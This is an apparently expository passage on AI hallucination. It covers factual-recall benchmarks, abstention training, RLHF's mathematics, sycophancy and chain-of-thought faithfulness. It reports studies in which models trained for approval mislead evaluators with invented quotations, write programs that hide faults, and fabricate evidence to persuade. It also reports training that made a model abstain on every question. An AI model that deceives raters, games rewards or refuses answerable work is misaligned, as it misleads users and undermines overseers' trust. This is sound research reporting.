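*AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) is a benchmark of factual recall from a company that independently tests AI models. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. In the first tests, only three models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. In October 2026 the company removed the questions that had become too easy, and even then the best model scored 54.

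The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining, not how many questions it can answer. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the earlier question set, at 1%. A tiny model can decline questions as easily as a large one, even though accuracy rises strongly with size among models with downloadable weights (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

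The next table covers four leading models from the autumn of 2026. The scores come from the benchmark's page and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The share of wrong answers, the accuracy of Opus 5.5, the hallucination rate of Fable 5.1 and the last column are approximate values calculated from those scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
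|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 2 |

Each model in the table gives more correct answers and more wrong answers than the one above it, so the best model depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.1 leads with no penalty, and Carbon leads with a penalty of 1 or 3. Argon overtakes Carbon once the penalty reaches about 4, which corresponds to a confidence target of 80%. These rankings assume that the models would answer the same questions if told about the penalty, which may not be true.

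Newer models have not become more cautious. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. But GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate was 59%, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol.

Accuracy and the hallucination rate often rise together. On the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from about 22.0% to 23.8%. The hallucination rate rose more because its denominator excludes correct answers and therefore shrinks as a model gets more questions right. Correct and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points, so the net score did not change.

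Other upgrades had a better tradeoff between correct and wrong answers. Carbon answered ten more questions per hundred correctly than Argon and only two or three more incorrectly. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 gained seven points on the benchmark over Opus 4.8, although its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

Artificial Analysis has also taken a step toward the reform that Kalai and colleagues want. Its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, combines nine benchmarks and gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the second part is 100% minus the hallucination rate, guessing no longer always raises the expected score. For a model that has answered a share c of the questions correctly and none wrongly, one more answer raises the index on average only if its chance of being right exceeds 1/(3 −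 2c). This threshold is stricter for more knowledgeable models, rising from one third for a model with no correct answers yet to about 61% for one that has answered 68% of the questions correctly.

In a long document, a model abstains by leaving out individual claims rather than declining the whole question, as it can with a short one. Harvey LAB-AA, another benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, covers 120 legal tasks in which an AI agent reads case documents and writes memos, deposition summaries and similar papers. In version 1.1, three judges grade each criterion, but a document with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every criterion. A blank page also gets no credit, so submitting a doubtful memo can't lower the score. Adding a doubtful claim that no criterion requires can lower it, because the whole document loses credit if the claim turns out to be a material hallucination.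 This scoring discourages padding but gives a model no reason to decline a task.

### Rewarding abstention in training

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used this method to teach two small models when to abstain. The models answered multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and the reward for abstaining varied. Before training and without the fifth option, Qwen-3-4B answered 67.5% of the questions correctly and Granite-3.3-2B 46.8%. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

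| Reward for abstaining | Ideal threshold | Qwen: correct, wrong, abstained | Granite: correct, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6, 39.3, 0 | 49.1, 50.8, 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0, 33.3, 6.5 | 46.4, 46.4, 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7, 27.0, 16.0 | 15.0, 6.0, 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0, 10.3, 41.0 | 0, 0, 100 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, the threshold equaled the chance that a random guess among four options is correct, so a model had nothing to gain by abstaining, and neither model abstained. As the reward rose, both abstained more. At 0.3, Qwen's error rate was 22 points lower than before training, but it also lost nearly 20 points of correct answers. Its abstentions were better than random, since declining 41% of the questions at random would have left about 40% correct instead of 48%. With only around 100 test questions, differences of a few points mean little.

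Granite stopped answering altogether at 0.3, although it had answered nearly half the questions correctly. This is much worse than the scoring rule requires, because a model that could even roughly estimate its own reliability would still answer the easiest questions.

### Why a model can stop answering

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how penalizing wrong answers in training can make a model abstain too often. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. A model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. It would average −0.6 points per question by answering everything and 0.3 by answering only the first half. Early in training, it answers nearly everything and loses points, so training pushes it to answer less. If the decisions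 for different questions share parameters, this also makes it less likely to answer the questions it would get right.

If P is the probability of answering, the training signal from the reward is proportional to P(1 − P). That factor is 0.25 when P is 50% but less than 0.01 when P is 1%. By the time the model should start answering the easy questions again, it gets almost no signal to do so. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should counteract this. But Che and colleagues prove that the signal from the usual form of this penalty has the same factor, so it shrinks too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.6 toward 0, which makes training look successful.

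In their analysis, the collapse happens only when three conditions all hold. Answering everything must score worse than answering nothing, the questions must share a limited set of parameters, and abstaining must be an action that the model chooses during training. In the medical test, with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, answering everything would have earned Granite about −0.06 per question and Qwen 0.35. Granite was therefore the only model that met the first condition, and the only one that collapsed. Two models are a small sample, though, and Jha and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

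The theorems describe a simplified decision layer, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that their extension to full text does not cover ordinary transformers. But their experiments show the same pattern in real language models. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. A larger model, trained only once, later began to answer again, which the theory also predicts.

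Training can also fail by producing a model that never abstains. When Jha and colleagues gave Granite open-ended math problems, it answered "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model produces, and with eight attempts per problem, roughly one problem in 400 would produce an abstention to learn from. After training, the model never abstained. Training it first on examples in which 30% of the answers were "I don't know" fixed this, but the model then abstained on 39% of the problems and solved 35%, down from about half.

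### Making the target count

He and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers put a different confidence target in each prompt and set the penalty to match. The model behaved much the same whatever the target. He and colleagues attribute this to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method that samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation.

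The division removes the effect of the penalty's size except in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. If six of eight answers are correct and two are wrong, then after the division each correct answer counts as +0.58 and each wrong one as −1.73, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. Che and colleagues found a related effect in models that have almost stopped answering, where the same division moves the learned threshold to 50% whatever the intended penalty.

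He and colleagues keep the subtraction but drop the division. Because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, they gradually scale down all the rewards for high targets during training. This scaling leaves the ideal threshold unchanged because it multiplies every reward for a given target by the same positive number. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way and tested it on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science and factual knowledge. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%.

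The model responded to the target, which earlier methods had not achieved. But at a target of 90% it was right only 81% of the time, so a user can't treat the number in the prompt as a guarantee.

Che and colleagues train their model to answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The model earns a reward for a correct answer and a further score of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The expected score is highest when c equals q, and the pull toward q is proportional to q − c, so it doesn't fade at zero confidence. After training, the developer hides every answer whose reported confidence is below the target. In their experiments, this raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together. Unlike He and colleagues' method, this one needs a separate rule to decide which answers users see.

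Retrieved documents don't remove the need for such training, because a model can misread them or fail to notice that the answer is missing. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when an older model, Llama 3 8B, answered questions with documents supplied, many of its wrong answers had confidence above 80%. It also sometimes said "I don't know" to questions that it nearly always got right when it answered. Their training method therefore penalizes confident errors more than hesitant ones and adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question.

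The adjustment uses the model's other attempts at the same question. If one attempt was right and five were wrong, the method estimates a probability of about 94% that the model's accuracy is below one half, and abstaining scores 0.44. If five were right and one was wrong, abstaining scores −0.44. Zhang and colleagues report more accurate answers and fewer hallucinations on three sets of questions, and a 30.8% lower average calibration error.

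### Fewer errors without fewer correct answers

A model on the frontier can't remove errors without losing some correct answers, because even a poor guess is sometimes right. If a method removes errors without losing correct answers, either the model has learned something new or it was not on the frontier to begin with.

Prompting experiments leave the model's knowledge unchanged. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, asked GPT-5 mini questions about mostly obscure facts. In their method, the model states its confidence, and the prompt lists the points for each outcome and principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention they made the model guess, which showed whether it had withheld a correct answer. The table gives results as shares of all questions, calculated from their figures.

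| Method | Answered | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 97% | 45% | 52% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 20% |
| Showing only the most confident answers | 56% | 38% | 18% |
| Asking for "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 23% | 6% |

Moving from the first row to I-CALM reduces errors by 32 points and correct answers by nine. Moving from I-CALM to the last row reduces both by another 14 points, so more correct answers are lost for each error avoided, as in the invented test. I-CALM was not on the frontier for this model, since ranking the answers by stated confidence gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones at the same coverage. Averaged over three models, though, I-CALM was better at separating errors from correct answers.

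The announced points were 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%. GPT-5 mini was right on only 64.5% of the questions it answered.

Models may also contain information about their own limits that they fail to use. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on questions that have no definite answer or whose answer is missing from the supplied text. They compared how likely each model was to start an answer with how likely it was to start a phrase such as "Unsure". The balance usually shifted toward abstaining when a question was unanswerable, but answering was still more likely on 27% of those questions. Parts of the network in the earlier layers made answering more likely, and later parts counteracted them, often too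 weakly. A small classifier that read the activity of these parts made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than picking the model's likelier option did, and wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often.

On unanswerable questions, these models could therefore have improved on one side of the tradeoff without getting worse on the other. Questions about obscure facts may be harder, because nothing in the question indicates that the answer is missing.

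A few training results also show errors falling without a visible drop in correct answers. In one of their medical tests, Jha and colleagues first trained Granite to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong, and then used reinforcement learning. Its errors fell from 53.2% to 45.0% while correct answers stayed at 47%, but that is a difference of about eight questions. Granite gained more in mathematics, but not through abstention. It got better at the problems, so correct answers rose from 49.6% to 66.0% and errors fell by the same amount.

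Larger cuts in error through abstention alone have also reduced the number of correct answers. When He and colleagues raised the confidence target from 10% to 90%, wrong answers fell from roughly 26% of all questions to 10%, and correct answers fell from about 55% to 41%.

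## Training on human preferences

He and colleagues could reward their model for correct answers because every question had an answer key. Requests for advice or explanations have no key, so developers usually show people two answers, ask which is better, and train the model toward the kind of answer people choose. This directly makes the model's answers more plausible to raters. Whether it also makes them more accurate depends on how well the raters can tell true answers from false ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia. A rater may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney, the country's largest and best-known city, to the plain correct answer, "Canberra".

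### Turning comparisons into a reward

Developers first fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x,y). They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r(x,A) − r(x,B).

If two outputs have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-unit lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring output to 73%, and a two-unit lead raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

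In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these scores serve as the rewards for the language model's answers. Developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, which is a copy of the language model from before this stage. For each prompt, training looks for the distribution of answers π that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where the average is over answers drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with natural logarithms, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a small β, the model can move far from where it started.

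### The formula for the trained model

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the quantity to be maximized turns it into

β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best choice is therefore π = π*, or

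π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

Training shifts the reference model's probabilities toward answers with a high reward. If one answer has a reward Δ higher than another, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e^(Δ/β).

Suppose the reference model gives a hedged but true answer 70% of the time and a confident false one 30% of the time. If raters favor the false answer by one unit and β is 0.5, its weight grows by a factor of e² ≈ 7.39, and its probability rises to 0.3 × 7.39 / (0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7) = 76%. If raters favor the true answer by the same margin, the false answer's probability falls to 5.5%. The table shows the share of false answers after training for other values of β.

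| β | Raters favor the false answer | Raters favor the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 21% |
| 1 | 54% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.002% |

A slight bias among raters can have a large effect. If 55% of them prefer the false answer, its reward is only 0.2 units higher than the true answer's, but with β = 0.1 its share of the model's answers rises from 30% to 76%.

The formula has no term for truth. The reward alone determines the direction of the change, so preference training tends to make falsehoods more common when raters misjudge, though no theorem shows that this is inevitable. When raters prefer the true answer, the same training makes the output both more convincing and more accurate.

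The formula proves a tradeoff between reward and closeness to the reference model. If the reference model wrote exactly as people do, any training that raised the reward would make the output less realistic, even if the training removed only falsehoods. In the example, the total variation distance from the reference model is 0.46 when raters favor the false answer and about 0.25 when they favor the true one.

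Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula without a separate reward model. The expression for r above gives the reward of any answer in terms of π and π_ref, plus a term β log Z that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels when we compare two answers. Developers can therefore put the difference in rewards into the Bradley–Terry model and train the language model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

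### When average preferences mislead

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the tilted distribution to find exactly when training makes an unwanted kind of answer more common. Let p be the share of such answers before training, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(r/β) over the unwanted answers and over all the others. The share then changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

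In the example, the increase is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 1)/2.92 = 0.46, which takes the false answer from 30% to 76%. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the reference model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, so the same reward then changes the rate of false answers less. If the reference model gives the false answer only 1% of the time, the reward raises that to about 7%.

When β is large, whether training raises or lowers the share of false answers depends only on which group has the higher average reward. When β is small, the few answers with the highest rewards matter most, so training can raise the share of false answers even if raters prefer true ones on average. Suppose, with invented figures, that true answers score 0, while nine in ten false answers are clumsy and score −1, and the tenth is very convincing and scores 2. False answers then average −0.7. Light training with β =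 5 lowers their share from 30% to 27.5%, but heavy training with β = 0.5 raises it to 71%, nearly all of it the convincing kind.

The reverse can happen when developers fit the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, the average reward gap between an unwanted answer and a good one has the same sign as the average log-odds that raters choose the unwanted one. A few overwhelming preferences can therefore outweigh many mild ones. If 60% of raters choose the unwanted answer in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the good answers get the higher average reward.

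### What raters reward

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives early evidence on how raters judge quality. Crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models, and other crowdworkers marked errors in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the request lowered it much less.

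In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write either assertively or cautiously, and carefully checked a subset of the outputs themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did and missed the most in assertive texts. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious texts had more.

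Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Hosking and colleagues note that this doesn't show which caused the other, since good answers may also sound more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models with the same quality scores. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

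Raters may also reward sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is wrong. In a 2023 study cited by Shapira and colleagues, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. One reason may be that raters share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because an independent rater is less likely to share the false belief.

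One study measured how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. In its prompts, the user either added a wrong suggestion to a factual question or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

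They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement, and less common on the other prompts. The same reward model can therefore make a language model more truthful on some questions and less truthful on others. Over all the prompts, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than its predecessor.

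*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is built into preference training and that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a choice between two answers loses most of what the rater values but keeps the surface feature of agreement. More comparisons from equally biased raters would indeed reproduce the bias more precisely. But on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward was higher for correction than for agreement, which shows that comparisons can carry information about truth as well as agreement. Developers can also add other information, such as labels that mark which answers are factually correct.

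Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts β log(m₁/m₀), if that number is positive, from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. If the false answer in the earlier example counts as such an endorsement, the correction is one unit, and that answer's share stays at 30%. The correction doesn't remove the sycophancy the model started with. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to identify which of the users' beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues did not test it, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

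### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train one seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model chose between two answers to each question and argued for its choice. For this task they tried two reward models, one fitted to judgments on the task itself and one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage available, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

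| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the outputs were hardly more correct. After training, the first model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented quotations. The faulty programs became harder to read and often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote for them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the outputs became more correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

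Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious flaws in the training setup (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code gave the model only the first few hundred. They estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage, so they could score only how convincing an argument sounded by itself. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

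They repeated the training on questions with the general reward, using a newer model, complete passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy again stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the failure to learn. They found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming prompts, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study.

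The evaluators in the original study approved more wrong answers, but neither the model nor the reward had access to the evidence during training, so arguing more persuasively was nearly the only way to earn a higher reward. When both had the evidence, the same kind of preference reward made the model more accurate.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the reward. They trained small Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in cases based on criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger language model. The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

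The stubborn juror started at a probability of 10%, which the four-billion-parameter prosecutor raised by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after it. Invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained model used false information in 73% of cases with a neutral juror and in nearly all cases with the stubborn one. The use of false information also carried over to two settings the models had not trained on, persuading a buyer to view a house and persuading a patient to follow nutrition advice.

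Wei and colleagues compared 42 persuasion strategies across 8,800 conversations. False evidence, misrepresentation and pressure to change one's belief were among the strategies most strongly linked to success, but logical argument was also linked to it. The reward was the same for honest and dishonest persuasion, so it didn't force the models to lie.

When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether the evidence supported claims the models had invented, they often answered yes, so many of the inventions were not deliberate deception. Training made the models worse at recognizing fabrications, even though the fabrications became easier to spot. Teaching the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. The best balance came from combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for dishonest strategies.

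The same language model acted as the juror and identified the fabrications in this experiment, so the figures may not carry over to human jurors. The reward was also more extreme than an ordinary preference reward, because raters who compare two answers can penalize a falsehood they notice.

### Confidence after training

Biased raters could have caused GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning, but the tilting formula predicts some loss of calibration even when the reward is perfectly truthful.

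Suppose a model is asked many questions that it can't tell apart, each with two possible answers. It gives one answer 70% of the time, and that answer is correct on 70% of the questions, so the model is calibrated. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the usual answer's average reward is 0.7 and the other's is 0.3. With β = 0.5, training raises the usual answer's probability from 70% to 84% and the model's accuracy from 58% to 64%. As β approaches 0, the probability approaches 100% and the accuracy approaches 70%. In both cases the model is no longer calibrated, because the usual answer is still correct on only 70% of the questions.

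This kind of miscalibration accompanies a gain in accuracy and weakens the calibration theorem's lower bound on hallucination. But it also makes the model's probabilities less informative to users and developers, who might otherwise use them to decide when the model should abstain.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, found a similar problem in models at Meta that reasoned in writing about whether a post broke the company's rules before giving a verdict. The probability of the verdict was nearly always close to 0 or 1, because the written reasoning had usually already determined it. Averaging over several independent pieces of reasoning gave more useful scores. The models were rewarded mainly for correct labels rather than for answers people preferred, so extreme confidence isn't unique to training on human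 preferences.

A developer could avoid some of this by keeping prediction and preferences separate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares training a model to report calibrated probabilities with building the user's preferences into its training. With calibrated probabilities, users who face different consequences for errors can apply different thresholds to the same model, as with the penalties for wrong answers in the abstention test.

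Gans proves that, under certain conditions on how models learn, the separate approach is at least as good for every such decision. Training on preferences can blur the difference between likely and unlikely cases, and no later threshold can restore it. Training on preferences can still be better when people find probabilities hard to use. Gans also analyzes RLHF as a tilt of the kind derived above and concludes that it helps when the reward matches true quality but can amplify the error when it doesn't.

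### Adding accuracy to the reward

Adding a reward for accuracy may not correct for biased approval, because a model can often make fewer errors just by saying less. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but only because the explanations contained fewer statements to get wrong. Liu and colleagues found no improvement in how well the explanations followed the evidence.

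Chaduvula and colleagues changed the preference data instead. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each answer in a large set of comparisons as factual or not. If the preferred answer contained errors and the rejected one did not, they swapped the preference labels. They also created pairs by inserting errors into correct answers. Their method, F-DPO, trains on this data with a modified form of DPO that gives more weight to pairs in which only one answer is factual.

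Seven models answered new prompts from the same collection. GPT-4o mini scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and any answer below 5 counted as a hallucination.

| Model | Before | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
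| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made hallucinations more common in five of the seven models. F-DPO made them less common in every model except the smallest Gemma, which hallucinated less with no further training. Helpfulness scores on the same prompts rose for all seven.

Chaduvula and colleagues also trained five of the models with ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs, without the extra push, which tests the role of the reward more directly. All five hallucinated less than they did after the same training on the uncorrected pairs. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.6%. The only difference was which response was preferred in some pairs, and the tilting formula predicts that this change would reduce hallucination.

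The gains were much smaller on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests. Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the first test, got slightly worse, with its hallucination rate rising from 1.7% to 3.0% and its helpfulness score falling from 8.21 to 8.00. Helpfulness improved for Llama 3.2 1B and changed little for the other models. On the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

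GPT-4o mini both labeled the training data and scored the main results, so the models may have partly learned its particular standards. Its scores correlated with human judgments at 0.8 on a sample. Chaduvula and colleagues describe F-DPO's answers on TruthfulQA as more cautious and concise, but they don't report how much of the improvement came from making fewer claims.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic checker to split each long answer into claims and search the web for support. It reports precision, the share of claims with support, and detail, the number of supported claims. GPT-4o also judged whether each answer was better than the original model's.

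The first experiment compared two reasoning models with similar models that don't reason before answering. QwQ-32B had a precision of 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers 68% of the time. QwQ's answers also contained more supported claims, averaging 27.3 against 21.9. DeepSeek-R1 had lower precision and fewer supported claims than DeepSeek-V3, yet GPT-4o preferred R1's answers 55% of the time. An AI judge of overall quality, like a human judge, can favor the less accurate model.

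Chen and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about factual questions before answering. They trained every version on sample answers first, then used either DPO or reinforcement learning. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. "Relevance" is a bonus for answers that a language model judged better than the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to the original model |
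|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| DPO on precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reward for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reward for precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Reward for precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision made these answers less relevant without shortening them. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for detail made this worse, because true but irrelevant statements raise both precision and the number of supported claims.

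The relevance bonus largely solved the problem. With precision and relevance in the reward, the model made more supported claims than before, and its unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. GPT-4o also preferred its answers slightly more often than the original model's. Training improved accuracy, detail and judged quality together, so the original model was well short of the frontier.

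The trained versions show some conflict between precision and preference, since GPT-4o chose the most precise version's answers least often. On the hardest set of questions, the version trained for precision and relevance raised precision from 22.2% to 54.8%, but GPT-4o chose its answers only 47.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues used no human raters, so they did not test whether people would prefer the more accurate answers.

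## Whether a chain of thought can be both convincing and true to the computation

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B learned to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answered. Even if its claims are accurate, a chain of thought may lack process faithfulness, which requires the text to reflect what produced the answer.

Blau and Michaeli's theorem doesn't carry over directly to chains of thought, because it depends on detail lost from an original picture. A chain of thought has to match the model's own computation, which happens inside the system that writes the text. A particular model may be unable to put its computation into words, but no information has been lost that would limit every possible system.

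The computation that a model's reasoning text should match can also change, unlike an original photograph, which stays the same whatever the algorithm returns. A developer who finds a gap between the text and the computation can train the model to change either one.

### A system whose reasoning is its computation

A simple program is enough to rule out a general impossibility theorem. It multiplies 84 by 25 as children learn to at school, and it computes the last line only from the two lines already printed:

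84 × 20 = 1,680

84 × 5 = 420

1,680 + 420 = 2,100

The steps are correct and easy to follow, a pupil might write the same ones, and the program uses them to get its answer. As with converting dates, the frontier is a single point, so there is no tradeoff between plausibility and faithfulness here.

A language model can be part of such a system. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a method by Qing Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program, for example in Python, which is then run to get the answer. If John has five apples and gives two to Jane, the program subtracts 2 from 5. The program is guaranteed to show how the answer was calculated, but not why the model translated the question as it did. If the question added that a professor believes the answer is 4, and the model therefore wrote 5 − 1, the program wouldn't show that the 1 came from the professor's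 opinion. The paper also notes that the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that can't be put into symbols.

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Reasoning text is causally faithful if the answer depends on it, and explanatorily faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. Text written after the answer cannot be causally faithful, but it can still be explanatorily faithful.

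### When a conflict arises

Plausible and faithful reasoning conflict if the explanations people find natural name different causes from the real ones. Suppose that every question on a test comes with a hint, that the hint decides 60% of a model's answers, and that natural explanations credit a hint 5% of the time. If the model's texts credit the hint at a rate m, the triangle inequality gives

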